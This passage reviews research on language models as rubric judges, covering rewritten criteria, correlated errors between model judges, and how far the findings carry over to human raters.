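Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tried to improve rubrics by rewriting the criteria on which judges disagreed most. Five language models from three companies graded news summaries, and an editing model rewrote the criteria. Agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Their agreement with human experts didn't detectably change, and the estimated change was slightly negative. Rewriting the same number of other criteria barely raised agreement among the judges, so the gain depended on targeting the disputed ones. The method had no detectable benefit on HealthBench or on a set of conversations.

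Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared the errors of ordinary language models with those of Jev, a different kind of system that returns only probabilities, without explanations. The language models repeated 96 percent of the errors about which Jev was most confident, whereas independent mistakes would have matched about half the time. More expensive models from the same companies also repeated these errors, and showing a judge one criterion at a time instead of the whole rubric made no real difference. On criteria with graded levels, the judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels.

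The human labels may be part of the cause, since people disagree with one another and the raters may have followed unwritten conventions that the models didn't know. But Rao and Callison-Burch also cite two studies from 2025, one covering more than 350 models, which found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. If so, stronger models could converge on the same split and the same answer without either being correct. They have learned from much of the same text, and many have had similar training afterwards.

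Some of these findings should apply directly to human judges. The combining rule determines how many points an answer gains or loses when somebody splits a bundle, and the effect of allowing one "no" in a checklist, so both would be the same if people had given the step judgments. People and models also split factual sentences similarly. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), ChatGPT and human annotators divided 211 of 277 sentences into the same number of claims, and the wording of those claims mostly overlapped.

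The sizes of the other effects probably don't carry over between people and models. A 90-second limit doesn't make a model frantic, and a person probably wouldn't give the same verdict after reading a criterion with the opposite meaning. People also bring different experiences to a question, while models with overlapping training data are more like copies of Hugh. If an accountant, a nurse and a retired teacher separately list what matters in a job and reach the same verdict, they have had more chances to disagree than three such models.
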